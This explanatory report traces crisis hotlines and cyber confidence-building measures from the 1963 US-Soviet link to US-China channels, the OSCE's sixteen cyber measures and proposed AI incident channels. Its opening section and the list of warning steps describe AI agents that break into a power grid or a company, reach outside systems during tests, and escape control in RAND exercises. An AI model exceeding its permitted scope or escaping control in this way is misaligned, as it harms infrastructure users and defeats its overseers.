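# Cyber confidence-building measures and proposed AI crisis hotlines

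## What a crisis channel is and what it has to do

A crisis channel is a standing arrangement that lets governments reach each other quickly about a dangerous event. It is meant to keep one side from mistaking an accident or a third party's attack for a hostile act by the other. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Governments later applied the idea to cyber incidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel for AI, which the US government now officially calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

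A hypothetical case shows what a crisis channel is for. A company in one country builds an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks with little supervision. The agent breaks into a power company's network in another country, and several districts lose electricity. Engineers there can see that the commands came from servers abroad, but not why they were sent. The developer may have lost control of the agent during a test, criminals may have stolen it, the developer's government may have ordered the attack, or a third government may have used the agent to frame that government. Officials have a few hours to decide how to respond, because further commands could shut down the rest of the grid. The people best placed to explain what happened work for a company in the country under suspicion.

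The case is hypothetical, but parts of it have already happened. By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each reported models that reached outside systems or went beyond their intended scope during cybersecurity tests, according to Fuentes (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic y Meta tienen agentes de IA que toman decisiones*.

### Why officials can misread an incident

Attribution means deciding who caused an incident and whether they meant to. It is slow because it involves several questions that need different evidence. Investigators first trace the traffic, often through machines whose owners know nothing about it, which requires logs from companies in several countries. Then they have to connect the last machine to a person or an organisation. They establish intent last, and it leaves the fewest traces. AI agents make this harder, because knowing who built or started an agent does not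 settle whether anyone told it to attack. Much of the evidence about that is in the developer's own records.

Four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, illustrate how much a government's response depends on who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercises, in which analysts and current and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers. In the first half, they faced a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody could tell them who was behind it. If China had done it, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves in the Taiwan Strait. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both. They learned only in the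 second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had wrongly blamed China and acted on it would by then have spent a week mobilising against a country whose help it needed.

The players also leaned towards more aggressive responses when they could not tell whether further attacks were coming. This is one way a misreading can escalate. It can also escalate through precautions, because a government that raises its military alert for fear of an attack looks from outside like one preparing to attack.

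An exercise cannot show how likely any of this is, and RAND's designers deliberately chose a loss-of-control scenario. Real cyber operations have been calmer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations, mainly because of a shortage of experts, which he expects AI to ease. The fear of escalation therefore rests mostly on forecasts of larger and faster incidents, and past incidents give it limited support.

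### The terms

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that a state takes to make its actions easier for other states to understand, such as exchanging contact details or publishing a national cyber policy. Many of these measures are meant for calm periods and involve no urgent communication. A crisis channel has a narrower purpose, which is to carry messages when something dangerous has happened. A hotline is a crisis channel that links two named offices directly by voice, text or video.

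A point of contact is an official or office that a state has named for others to reach about cyber incidents. Policy contacts are diplomats who can speak about what their government intends, while technical contacts deal with the affected networks. A hotline has equipment and a desk at each end, but a point of contact may be just a name, a telephone number and an email address on a shared list. The entry can become outdated when the official changes jobs, so governments send test messages, called communication checks, to see who answers and how fast.

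An incident notification is a message in which one government tells another that an incident has happened and what it knows about it. The government can send it over a hotline, to a point of contact or through an embassy. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. Official definitions of the term differ or do not exist, so two governments can share a channel for AI incidents and still disagree about which events warrant a notification.

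The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that includes the United States, Russia and Ukraine, has developed confidence-building measures for cyber incidents. According to the OSCE's *Cyber/ICT Security*, they include consultations to calm tensions over a possible incident and exchanges of national policy that help governments understand each other's intentions.

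### From the missile crisis to the message centres

Both superpowers had proposed better communication between leaders before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the crisis made the matter urgent. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the Soviet ambassador's anecdote that his embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a runner and could only hope that he would go straight to the Western Union office. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered to stop shipping arms to Cuba in return for an American pledge not to invade. A messenger brought his letter to the US embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., according to the embassy's note in the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). Officials passed it to the White House at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, according to a note on the copy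 in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962). Allowing for the seven-hour time difference, this took about eleven and a half hours. Two days later President Kennedy (1962), in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, answered a message that Moscow had broadcast, because the official text had still not reached him. In the same reply, he explained that an American aircraft had strayed over Soviet territory because its pilot had made a navigational error. Diplomats would now call this an incident notification, although it came only after a Soviet complaint.

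In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). Although popularly called the "red telephone", the link was a pair of teleprinters, machines that print text as it arrives over a wire. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Each government agreed to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the link to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

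The two countries agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which handle more routine messages. One is in the US State Department and the other is in what is now the Russian defence ministry, and they exchange the notices that arms-control agreements require, such as those of missile launches. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) describes them as separate from the heads-of-government hotline and as having no crisis-management role. The US center works around the clock, and its officers translate incoming notices from Russian and four other languages, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US center sent 1,182 notices and received 891 under the New START nuclear treaty alone, according to *Nuclear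 Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

This routine proved useful in an emergency unrelated to arms control. On 11 September 2001 the United States raised its military alert after the terrorist attacks, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage instead sent a message through the Centers, saying, "This is not directed at Russia." It is impossible to say how much danger the message averted. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that the Centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation, but concede that there is little public evidence of cause and effect. Ruhl points out that governments keep most crisis communications secret.

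### The steps a warning must pass

Gottemoeller and Zhukov say a crisis channel needs someone to pick up the message, pass it to the agencies that need it, and do so quickly. All three conditions concern the receiving end. They cover most of the problem for missile tests, because a government knows when it is about to launch a missile. After an AI incident, the sending government may know very little, so the list has to start earlier, with that government finding out what happened.

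A line can fail at any of the seven steps below. Even if each step independently succeeded nine times in ten, fewer than half of all warnings would get through. Readers can also use the list to examine the later history of the US–Chinese and OSCE channels, by asking which step failed when a message was late or unanswered.

1. The sender notices the incident. Governments will often depend on a company for this. In July 2026 an AI agent spent days hacking a company, and OpenAI, where the agent had been under test, noticed only a week later, according to Forbes México's *Agente de IA pasó días hackeando una empresa* (2026). Until then OpenAI had nothing to tell its government, and its government had nothing from OpenAI to pass on.

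2. The sender understands what happened. The players in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe wanted a way to analyse an AI model at short notice, and many thought that the government might have to borrow it from the AI companies, where most of the talent works. Dependence on a company has its own cost. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, the government had no trustworthy means of judging a model's risks and relied on voluntary assessments from the developer, who had an interest in the result.

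3. Someone has the authority to speak. In the same European exercise the state had publicly backed and funded the developer, so that acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoid most such hesitation, because the two governments settled the content and format of routine notices beforehand and officers can send them without asking a minister each time. Nobody can write an accident report in advance. Governments can, however, decide in advance who may send one.

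4. The message reaches the right office. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket. The notice never got to the defence ministry, for reasons that are still unknown. Russia's early-warning system detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put the strategic forces on high alert, and for several minutes the leadership considered whether to activate the briefcases that control nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice through the Russian Center would have found its way. That is plausible, since the Center sits inside the defence ministry, but it remains a guess.

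5. Someone answers. Round-the-clock staff and frequent tests take care of empty desks and broken equipment, and the two Centers test their line every two hours with a person at each end. Neither precaution helps if the officials on duty have orders not to pick up.

6. The recipient believes the message. A government that had ordered an attack might also call it an accident. A secure line can prove who sent a message, but it cannot prove that the message is true, and details that the recipient can check are worth more. Kennedy's account of the stray aircraft included its route and the pilot's emergency call on open radio, which Soviet listeners might have heard for themselves. For an AI agent the equivalent could be activity logs, or the addresses of the servers from which it worked.

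7. The recipient can act on it. In the case of the power company, the engineers need to know how to recognise the agent and cut it off, while the head of government needs grounds for calling off a retaliation. One message may not serve both. Smith and colleagues report that players doubted whether the US government could shut down only the systems at risk, and that it would need the help of the companies that build and run them. Even a notice that arrives on time and in the right format lowers the risk only according to "who reads the messages and how they react", as Gottemoeller and Zhukov write of the Centers.

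## 1998–2015: Washington and Beijing set up direct lines

In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards the island. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had no Chinese military number to call. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," he later told a Chinese naval officer, according to Kan (2014) in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a Congressional Research Service report.

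The two governments handled the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis without a hotline. China announced the dates and places of its exercises in advance, and US officials assured Beijing that the carriers would stay out of the strait. In *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, the Chinese scholar Wu (2008) credits such messages with reducing the risk of misjudgment. However, both governments were acting deliberately and knew what they wanted to tell each other. The next two crises began with accidents, and the governments communicated less well even though their presidents had a hotline by then.

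### The two channels of 1998

President Bill Clinton announced the presidential hotline in October 1997, during a visit by the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, according to the White House's *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin Joint Press Conference, 1997* (1997). Clinton said it would let the two leaders "confer at a moment's notice". Their governments signed the agreement in April 1998, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998) reported that Clinton first used the line that May, after India's nuclear tests, and talked with Jiang about South Asia for 40 minutes. Both leaders wanted to discuss the crisis, though neither country was a party to it.

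The second channel was a series of meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which US Defense Secretary William Cohen signed in Beijing in January 1998. Officers of the US Pacific Command meet Chinese officers, mainly from the navy, to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Kan describes the agreement as one "to talk about talking". It contains no procedure for contact during a crisis and no rules for how ships or aircraft should behave when they meet.

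### Belgrade, 1999

Shortly before midnight on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three journalists and wounded 21 embassy staff, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. A Chinese vice foreign minister summoned the US ambassador, James Sasser, that same afternoon in Beijing, but Presidents Clinton and Jiang did not speak as quickly. At a White House briefing on 10 May, a reporter asked whether Clinton felt snubbed because Jiang would not take his calls. Clinton's press secretary did not dispute that Jiang was refusing them, and replied that Clinton had sent a message offering to speak "when President Jiang is ready" and that it was up to Jiang to respond.

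Meanwhile, protesters were throwing paving stones at the US embassy in Beijing. Ambassador Sasser needed more police outside, so he telephoned the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Li Zhaoxing, and got him out of bed. Li promised to do his best, according to Time's *Collateral Damage*. Sasser got this answer on an ordinary telephone at a time when the US president could not get one at all.

Jiang took Clinton's call on the night of 14 May, more than six days after the bombing. Clinton had already received Li at the White House that day and written a message of condolence. On the call he apologised again and promised an investigation, and Jiang demanded that its results be made public, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). A US official later complained of an "inexplicable delay" in Jiang's willingness to talk, in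 remarks published by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The official also said that Chinese state media had held back reports of the American apologies for several crucial days.

In June an American envoy, Thomas Pickering, took the investigation's findings to Beijing. He blamed errors in several parts of the US government. China rejected the explanation, but the two sides agreed in July that the United States would pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and in December that it would pay $28 million for the building. China had also suspended high-level military exchanges, cutting off contacts that might have helped in another emergency.

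An earlier call would probably have changed little, because Jiang knew within hours whose bombs had hit the embassy and Clinton had apologised in public. Beijing doubted that the bombing was a mistake, and a phone call could not have proved that it was. Wu faults Washington for a slow and insufficient response and Beijing for adopting a "conspiracy theory".

### Hainan, 2001

At 9:07 a.m. on 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The American crew of 24 made an emergency landing at a Chinese naval air base, where soldiers surrounded the aircraft.

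Prueher, the admiral who had once wished for a telephone number, was now the US ambassador in Beijing. He recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026) that he tried to reach the foreign ministry, but it was not accepting calls from the embassy. Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official for East Asia, remembers that nobody in the Chinese leadership seemed to be available that Sunday morning. Americans heard later that most of the leaders had been out of town planting trees. Johnson's account appears in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016).

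Accounts differ on how long the silence lasted. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, writes that China answered no calls for 24 hours. It also quotes an embassy official, John Keefe, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The participants remember a shorter gap. Johnson puts Prueher's first meeting with Assistant Foreign Minister Zhou Wenzhong at 7 p.m., and Prueher recalls an urgent summons from the ministry at about 9 p.m. Their accounts imply a gap of ten to twelve hours, which is the better figure because the two men gave them independently.

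Some years later, at a seminar in Beijing, Admiral Dennis Blair, Prueher's successor in the Pacific, learned part of the reason the calls had not been returned. The navy, the army, the Communist Party secretary and the governor on Hainan had each reported to the capital. Beijing received five reports, and they disagreed. Chinese participants confirmed that officials had not worked out what to do. In that position, Blair says, it is "probably best just not to return the phone calls". The failure therefore began before any phone call, because Beijing did not yet know what had happened on its own territory and nobody below the leadership could speak for it.

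Even a message that was delivered was not always passed on. Some weeks before the collision, Blair had approved a warning to the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close. The US defence attaché delivered it, but Blair could never find out whether it was passed on after the first meeting. After the collision, the foreign ministry promised that American officials could see the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan kept them waiting until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the ministry's commitments did not necessarily bind the military.

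Letters worked better than phone calls. Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April with Qian Qichen, the vice premier who usually dealt with Washington, and Qian was "not available" when Secretary of State Colin Powell tried to call. Powell sent him a letter through the Chinese ambassador, and Qian replied in writing two days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001). The two governments then exchanged drafts of a letter for Prueher to sign. In the final version, of 11 April, the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's entry into Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. Washington maintained that this was not an apology, but the Chinese foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, wrote in his memoirs that it was, and that he had consulted language experts to be sure.

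The crew flew home on 12 April, and the plane was returned disassembled by early July. China asked for about $1 million in costs and rejected an American offer of $34,567. Wu thinks mismanagement turned the collision into a crisis and again blames both sides, the United States for sending three destroyers and for President George W. Bush's strongly worded statement, and China for delaying the crew's release.

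Neither government appears to have used the presidential hotline. This did not lead Washington to misread the collision. Powell insisted from the start that it was an accident, and Blair agreed because he saw none of the intelligence signs that would accompany a planned move. The two countries lost time and goodwill because of the silence, but the evidence does not show that it brought them close to fighting.

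### Why the maritime talks lasted

The maritime agreement of 1998 existed so that the two sides could discuss events like the collision. But when they met about the collision on 18 April, China declined to use the agreement as the basis for the talks and sent diplomats instead of officers. American and Chinese officers were still meeting under the agreement in Shanghai in April 2025, according to The Watch.

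One reason is that the meetings recur. Officers expect an annual session and working groups in between. The schedule was never reliable, with no meetings in 2007 and no full session in 2011, but each time the officers could resume without negotiating a new forum.

The narrow subject also helped. China wanted to discuss the American surveillance flights themselves, while the United States wanted to discuss how to avoid collisions during them. This disagreement had led to an impasse by early 2005, so the two defence establishments opened a separate dialogue for policy disputes, which became the Defense Policy Coordination Talks in 2006. In 2008 the Chinese navy proposed bringing policy differences back into the maritime meetings, but the American side refused.

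The talks also had some practical use for both navies, which operate ships and aircraft in the same waters and want to avoid collisions. In 2006, after eight years of talks, they held their first joint search-and-rescue exercise. At a 2010 meeting in Honolulu, the Americans complained of unsafe manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft, and the Chinese complained of American reconnaissance, each speaking to the people who ran the other's operations.

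The survival of the meetings is weak evidence that they worked, however. Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in 2009 despite a decade of meetings. Randy Schriver, a former State Department official whom Kan cites, argued that China was more interested in stopping the surveillance than in making it safer. If so, better understanding would not have removed the danger. Blair recalls that Chinese pilots flew with much more discipline when American flights resumed in 2001, but he had fighters close by to protect the surveillance planes, which may explain the change better than any meeting.

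### The Defense Telephone Link

After the Hainan crisis, the two militaries still had no telephone line of their own. The Pentagon formally proposed one in February 2004, but the Chinese military gave no positive signal for more than three years. President Bush raised the matter with his Chinese counterpart, Hu Jintao, in September 2007, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, and China agreed in principle that November. A Pentagon official and a Chinese major general signed the agreement in Shanghai on 29 February 2008, according to Defense News' *China, U.S. To Create Hot Line* (2009).

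The Defense Telephone Link connects the Pentagon with the Chinese defence ministry over encrypted equipment. The defence secretary, the minister and senior officers can use it. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first test call in April 2008, congratulating his counterpart on a promotion. Baker (2008) notes in *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* that the United States already had more than 40 such links with other countries. A month after the call, the US commander in the Pacific used the link to arrange for two transport aircraft to bring earthquake relief to Sichuan.

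Neither side can simply call the other and expect an answer. In 2015 the two ministries added an annex on crisis notification, published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, which restates a 2008 rule that a caller should give 48 hours' notice for an ordinary call. The other side should reply to the request in writing within 24 hours and may decline. Both sides should then try to complete the call within 48 hours of the first proposal. In a crisis, "a call may be requested without advance notice." Press reports often simplify these rules to a 48-hour delay; an Associated Press article in The Independent, for example, describes the agreement as giving the other side "48 hours and up to respond".

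The request is a fairly long form that lists the names and titles of the caller and the intended recipient, the reason for the call, a proposed time and an alternative, and a choice of secure voice, video or an ordinary line. If the recipient is unavailable in a crisis, the recipient's side may offer someone else. If the two officials cannot agree on a time, either government may delegate the call to a lower level. The ministries may use an unsecured line when the secure one is down, and they should review all proposed calls once a year.

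The crisis exception therefore removes the caller's duty to give notice, so the rules do not impose a two-day wait in an emergency. But the other side still has 24 hours to reply, the whole mechanism is voluntary, and a prompt written refusal would satisfy it. The officials in the power-grid case at the start had only a few hours, so a reply at the deadline would come too late for them. The teleprinters of 1963 had an advantage because Washington could deliver a message to Moscow without first agreeing on who would talk and when. A caller to Beijing could get some of the same benefit by using the form's "reason" line to report what had happened, if the office that receives the form passes it on at once.

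In its first years, the link was used mostly for routine business. Gates did not use it in March 2009, when Chinese ships were harassing the American surveillance vessels. The Chinese chief of general staff did not promise to use it until 2011, according to his American counterpart. The Obama administration then chose to use it for ordinary business, and the two countries' defence chiefs and top officers spoke on it several times in 2013. But according to War on the Rocks, the link again seems to have gone unused in 2016, when a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, acknowledged the US ship's radio messages and then ignored them. China openly declined calls in 2022 and 2023.

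### The agreements of 2014 and 2015

At a summit in June 2013, Chinese leader Xi Jinping proposed to President Barack Obama that their militaries notify each other of major activities and agree on rules for encounters. Working groups met five times in the second half of 2014, and in November the two defence ministries concluded two memoranda. Both are confidence-building measures rather than crisis channels.

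Under the memorandum on notification, each ministry tells the other about major announcements in defence policy and strategy, and may invite it to observe exercises. The ministries name offices to handle this contact, and the same offices handle written requests for calls on the Defense Telephone Link. The United States also wanted advance notice of ballistic missile launches, and planned to seek it in a later annex.

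The second memorandum covers encounters between ships and between aircraft. It refers to existing rules rather than creating new law, including the international regulations against collisions at sea and a code for unplanned encounters that the Chinese navy and others had approved in April 2014. Under that code, crews contact each other directly by radio, which takes seconds and requires no permission from their governments. The first annex covers ships, and a second, added in September 2015, covers encounters in the air. Neither annex settled whether American surveillance near China was lawful, the question behind the 2001 collision.

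One of two more specialised contacts dating from 2015 was a direct line for space. The US military tracks satellites and debris, and its warnings of possible collisions had previously reached China through the foreign ministry. The new line was meant to let the two sides exchange such information directly, including about close approaches and tests.

The other contact came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015. The two presidents agreed that their governments would answer each other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity, and would set up a ministerial dialogue to review how promptly and how well they did so. They also promised, as part of the dialogue, a hotline for raising problems with a request, such as a failure to respond, at a higher level. Law enforcement and domestic security officials were to staff it, including officials from the US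 Justice Department and the Chinese Ministry of Public Security. The arrangement gave neither government a way to explain a cyberattack that the other might take for an act of war.

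## 2012–2016: The OSCE cyber measures and the US–Russian cyber hotline

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on three communication links for cyber incidents. The United States used one of them in October 2016 to accuse Russia of interfering in the US presidential election. In December 2013, the two countries and the other 55 OSCE states adopted confidence-building measures for cyberspace, the first such set from a regional organisation. These measures connect far more governments than the bilateral links but commit them to less.

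### How 57 states came to agree

*Building Cyber Confidence Between Adversaries* (2017) is the transcript of a briefing by the Helsinki Commission, the US agency that monitors OSCE commitments. In it, Jaisha Wray, a US State Department official who took part in the OSCE talks, explained the worry behind the measures. A cyberattack comes without the visible warning that troops gathering at a border might give, and a government that finds a foreign intruder in its networks may not know what the intruder intends. Tim Maurer of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, added that more than 30 countries were developing offensive cyber capabilities and had disclosed little about how they might use them.

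The OSCE takes decisions by consensus, so each of its 57 participating states has a veto. In April 2012 its Permanent Council, where the states' representatives meet every week in Vienna, adopted Decision 1039, which led to an informal working group to draft the measures. Americans talk about "cyber", while Russia and China prefer "information security", a much broader concept. The diplomats therefore settled on a neutral term, "information and communication technologies" (ICTs), which governments could also accept at the United Nations.

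The Permanent Council adopted the first eleven measures, Decision 1106, in Kyiv on 3 December 2013. The special meeting lasted ten minutes, according to the OSCE's *Special Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2013). The bargaining was already over, and the Russian delegation said it had taken "considerable efforts" by many delegations. Russia also attached a statement saying it would carry out the decision in line with the principle of non-interference and the right of states to govern the internet "in their national information space". Other governments could take this as a sign that Moscow might treat some questions about its networks as interference.

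Ukraine chaired the OSCE that year, and within four months Russia had seized Crimea. The working group kept meeting under a US chair, and on 10 March 2016 the council added five more measures in Decision 1202. The *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) lists the cyber decision as the first item on that day's agenda. Under the fourth item, Ukraine, the European Union, the United States and others spoke about Russia's "ongoing aggression against Ukraine". The Russian delegation said the cyber decision proved that consensus was possible "regardless of the political situation".

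Consensus was possible partly because the text gave each side something it wanted. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department* (2016) lists three Russian aims that negotiators took into account: voluntary measures, the key role for states in protecting critical networks, and authorised, protected channels for sensitive information. The American delegation stressed that companies, civil society and technical experts should help govern the internet. Decision 1202 accommodates both views, since measure 14 promotes partnerships with the private sector within the limits of national law and measure 15 covers collaboration between "legally-authorized authorities".

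Alex Crowther of the US National Defense University gave the Helsinki Commission another reason for Washington to keep negotiating. Most organisations had stopped talking to Russia after it seized Crimea, he said, but at the OSCE American officials could still put their views to the Russians in front of all their NATO allies.

### The sixteen measures

The measures serve four main purposes.

| Purpose | Measures | What states undertake, mostly on a voluntary basis |
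|---|---|---|
| Explaining national positions | 1, 4, 7, 9 | To share their views on threats (1), the steps they take to keep the internet open and secure (4), their national organisation, strategies and programmes (7), and a list of the terms they use, with definitions (9) |
| Reaching each other about an incident | 3, 8, 10, 13 | To hold consultations (3), name points of contact (8), exchange views through OSCE platforms (10), and run activities that support protected channels and clarify how to deal with requests (13) |
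| Protecting networks together | 2, 6, 14, 15, 16 | To help national agencies cooperate (2), have laws that allow quick exchanges about terrorist and criminal use (6), promote public-private partnerships (14), collaborate on critical infrastructure (15), and encourage the reporting of software vulnerabilities (16) |
| Keeping the talks going | 5, 11, 12 | To use the OSCE as a forum (5), send experts to at least three meetings a year (11), and hold workshops and seminars (12) |

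Only four of the sixteen OSCE measures deal directly with communication about an incident. The others are meant to make that communication easier by giving governments some knowledge of each other beforehand. States planned a first exchange of information by 31 October 2014 and annual exchanges after that, with each state deciding how much to disclose. If a foreign ministry has read another country's cyber strategy and knows which agency is in charge of that country's networks, it has less to find out during an emergency.

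None of the sixteen OSCE measures limits what states can do. Wray called measures that do this "stability measures", as distinct from transparency and cooperative measures, and said that the OSCE had none. In December 2016, press reports accused Russia of hacking the OSCE itself, which would not have broken any of the sixteen measures.

The states also did not agree on common definitions. Under Measure 9, they start with national lists of terms and will "endeavour to produce a consensus glossary" in the longer term. According to a ten-year review by the OSCE, Serbia took on the work and had collected more than 2,000 terms by October 2023, but there was no intention at that point to agree on common definitions. Measure 15 encourages each government to classify incidents by scale and seriousness under its own national system. The OSCE states therefore have no common threshold for when an incident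 calls for a message.

### Measure 3: consultations

Under measure 3, states "will on a voluntary basis and at the appropriate level hold consultations" to protect critical networks and to reduce the risk of misperception and of the political or military tension that may follow from the use of ICTs.

The words "on a voluntary basis" remove most of the obligation implied by "will." One government may propose a meeting, and the other may refuse without giving a reason. Each side also decides for itself which level is appropriate, so one could send a deputy minister and the other a network engineer. The measure does not define how serious an incident must be to warrant consultations, set a deadline for holding them, or commit either side to bring evidence. The Defense Telephone Link between Washington and Beijing is also voluntary, but its 2015 annex gives the ministry that receives a request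 24 hours to reply in writing.

The measure may still have some diplomatic use. Asking another government whether it was behind an intrusion can sound like an accusation. By citing measure 3, an official can present the question as part of a procedure that both governments have approved and whose stated purpose is to prevent misunderstandings. The recipient may still take it as an accusation.

### Measure 8: points of contact

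Measure 8 is more specific. It consists of four sentences, and they differ in how firmly they commit a government.

Under the measure's first sentence, states "will nominate a contact point to facilitate pertinent communications and dialogue" on the security of ICTs. Under the third, they will update the contact details every year and report any change within thirty days. Neither sentence contains "voluntarily" or "on a voluntary basis", although nearly all the other measures contain one or the other. Under the second sentence, states will voluntarily provide contact data for the national bodies that manage cyber incidents. Under the fourth, they will voluntarily set up ways to ensure "rapid communication at policy levels of authority", so that a concern can reach the officials responsible for national security.

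The wording is therefore firmest on maintaining a list and softer on speed and seniority, which matter more in an emergency. Even the firm sentences create no legal duty. The OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes all sixteen measures as non-binding, though every state has made a political commitment to follow them.

Measure 8 does not require a contact to answer. The states set no hours of duty, working language for calls or deadline for acknowledging messages, and they did not require contacts to have authority to speak for their governments. A state could name an official, confirm the entry each year, ignore every message and still comply with the wording. It would also comply if it left a departed official's name on the list for a month.

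The modest terms probably explain why so many governments accepted them. By 2023, 56 of the 57 states had named at least one contact, more than had carried out any other measure. A stricter measure, with a duty officer and a deadline for replies, would have cost small foreign ministries money and might have exposed large ones to awkward questions. Any one state could have blocked it under the consensus rule.

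### How a request would travel

The OSCE's network has technical contacts and policy contacts. Measure 8 provides for each separately, although it does not use those names. A technical contact typically works in a national computer emergency response team, which helps organisations deal with attacks on their networks.

Separate technical and diplomatic channels let engineers tell each other which servers are sending malicious commands, and how to block them, without discussing who is to blame. Diplomats can ask whether a foreign government ordered the commands, but they may not understand the server logs. If all technical warnings had to pass through a foreign ministry, they would arrive later and look more like political acts.

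The two decisions contain no step-by-step procedure for a request, but the wording of the measures suggests a likely route. Suppose that both countries in the opening power-grid case belong to the OSCE. The power company tells its national response team that someone has broken into its network. The team looks up the other country's technical contact in the OSCE's online directory. It then sends that contact the server addresses, the command times and a sample of the malicious code, and asks its counterpart to cut the servers off and preserve the logs.

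The foreign team might be able to help within hours if it can persuade the company that runs the servers to cooperate. If it needs a court order, the request goes through police cooperation instead, where the OSCE has promised under measure 6 not to duplicate existing channels.

Meanwhile the foreign ministry of the country under attack writes to the other side's policy contact to report the power cuts and ask what that government knows about them. The recipient almost certainly knows nothing, and has to ask the response team, the defence ministry, the intelligence services and perhaps the developer of the AI agent, then get permission to reply. Wray told the Helsinki Commission that naming contacts does not ensure that they all know exactly what to do when a call about an incident comes in.

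The diplomats' reply then has to agree with what the engineers have found. If the diplomats write that their government was not involved in the attack, but the engineers have found logs that point to a government server, the exchange will make matters worse. Officials in Beijing faced a similar problem after the Hainan collision. Using two contacts saves time on the technical side, but each capital has to combine the technical and diplomatic accounts before its leaders can rely on them.

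If no reply comes, the sender can propose consultations under measure 3, call an embassy or wait for the next expert meeting. The OSCE Secretariat maintains the directory, but neither decision tasks it with forwarding urgent messages or pressing for an answer. Confidentiality is another weak point. Under measure 16, information about software vulnerabilities should travel over protected channels, and measure 13 provides for activities to support such channels, but neither measure sets one up. Two governments without a secure line of their own may have to send details quickly by ordinary email or wait until they can send them safely.

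### The three US–Russian links of 2013

The United States and Russia adapted existing secure lines for cyber incidents. Obama and Putin (2013), in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*, announced three links on 17 June 2013, during a summit in Northern Ireland. Their governments had been discussing the subject for two years and had exchanged white papers, and their militaries had shared unclassified strategies.

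The first link connected the U.S. computer emergency response team, part of the Department of Homeland Security, with its Russian counterpart. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, the teams were to continuously exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory.

The second link, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, let either government make a formal inquiry about a cyber incident of national concern. The Centers already operated around the clock, so the new use needed no new building or equipment. The 1987 agreement had kept crisis management out of their work, but the presidents now allowed them to carry urgent messages meant to reduce the risk of "misperception, escalation and conflict".

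The third link is a secure voice line between the US Cybersecurity Coordinator in the White House and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. It was meant for use if a cyber incident led to a crisis that senior officials had to manage directly. The line was to be added to the system that already carried the leaders' hotline.

The links were apparently at different stages. The presidents said they had "established" the channel between the response teams and "authorized" the use of the Centers, but had only "directed officials" to set up the voice line. They also created a working group on cyber threats, which was supposed to start within a month. The group first met formally in Washington on 21 and 22 November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*.

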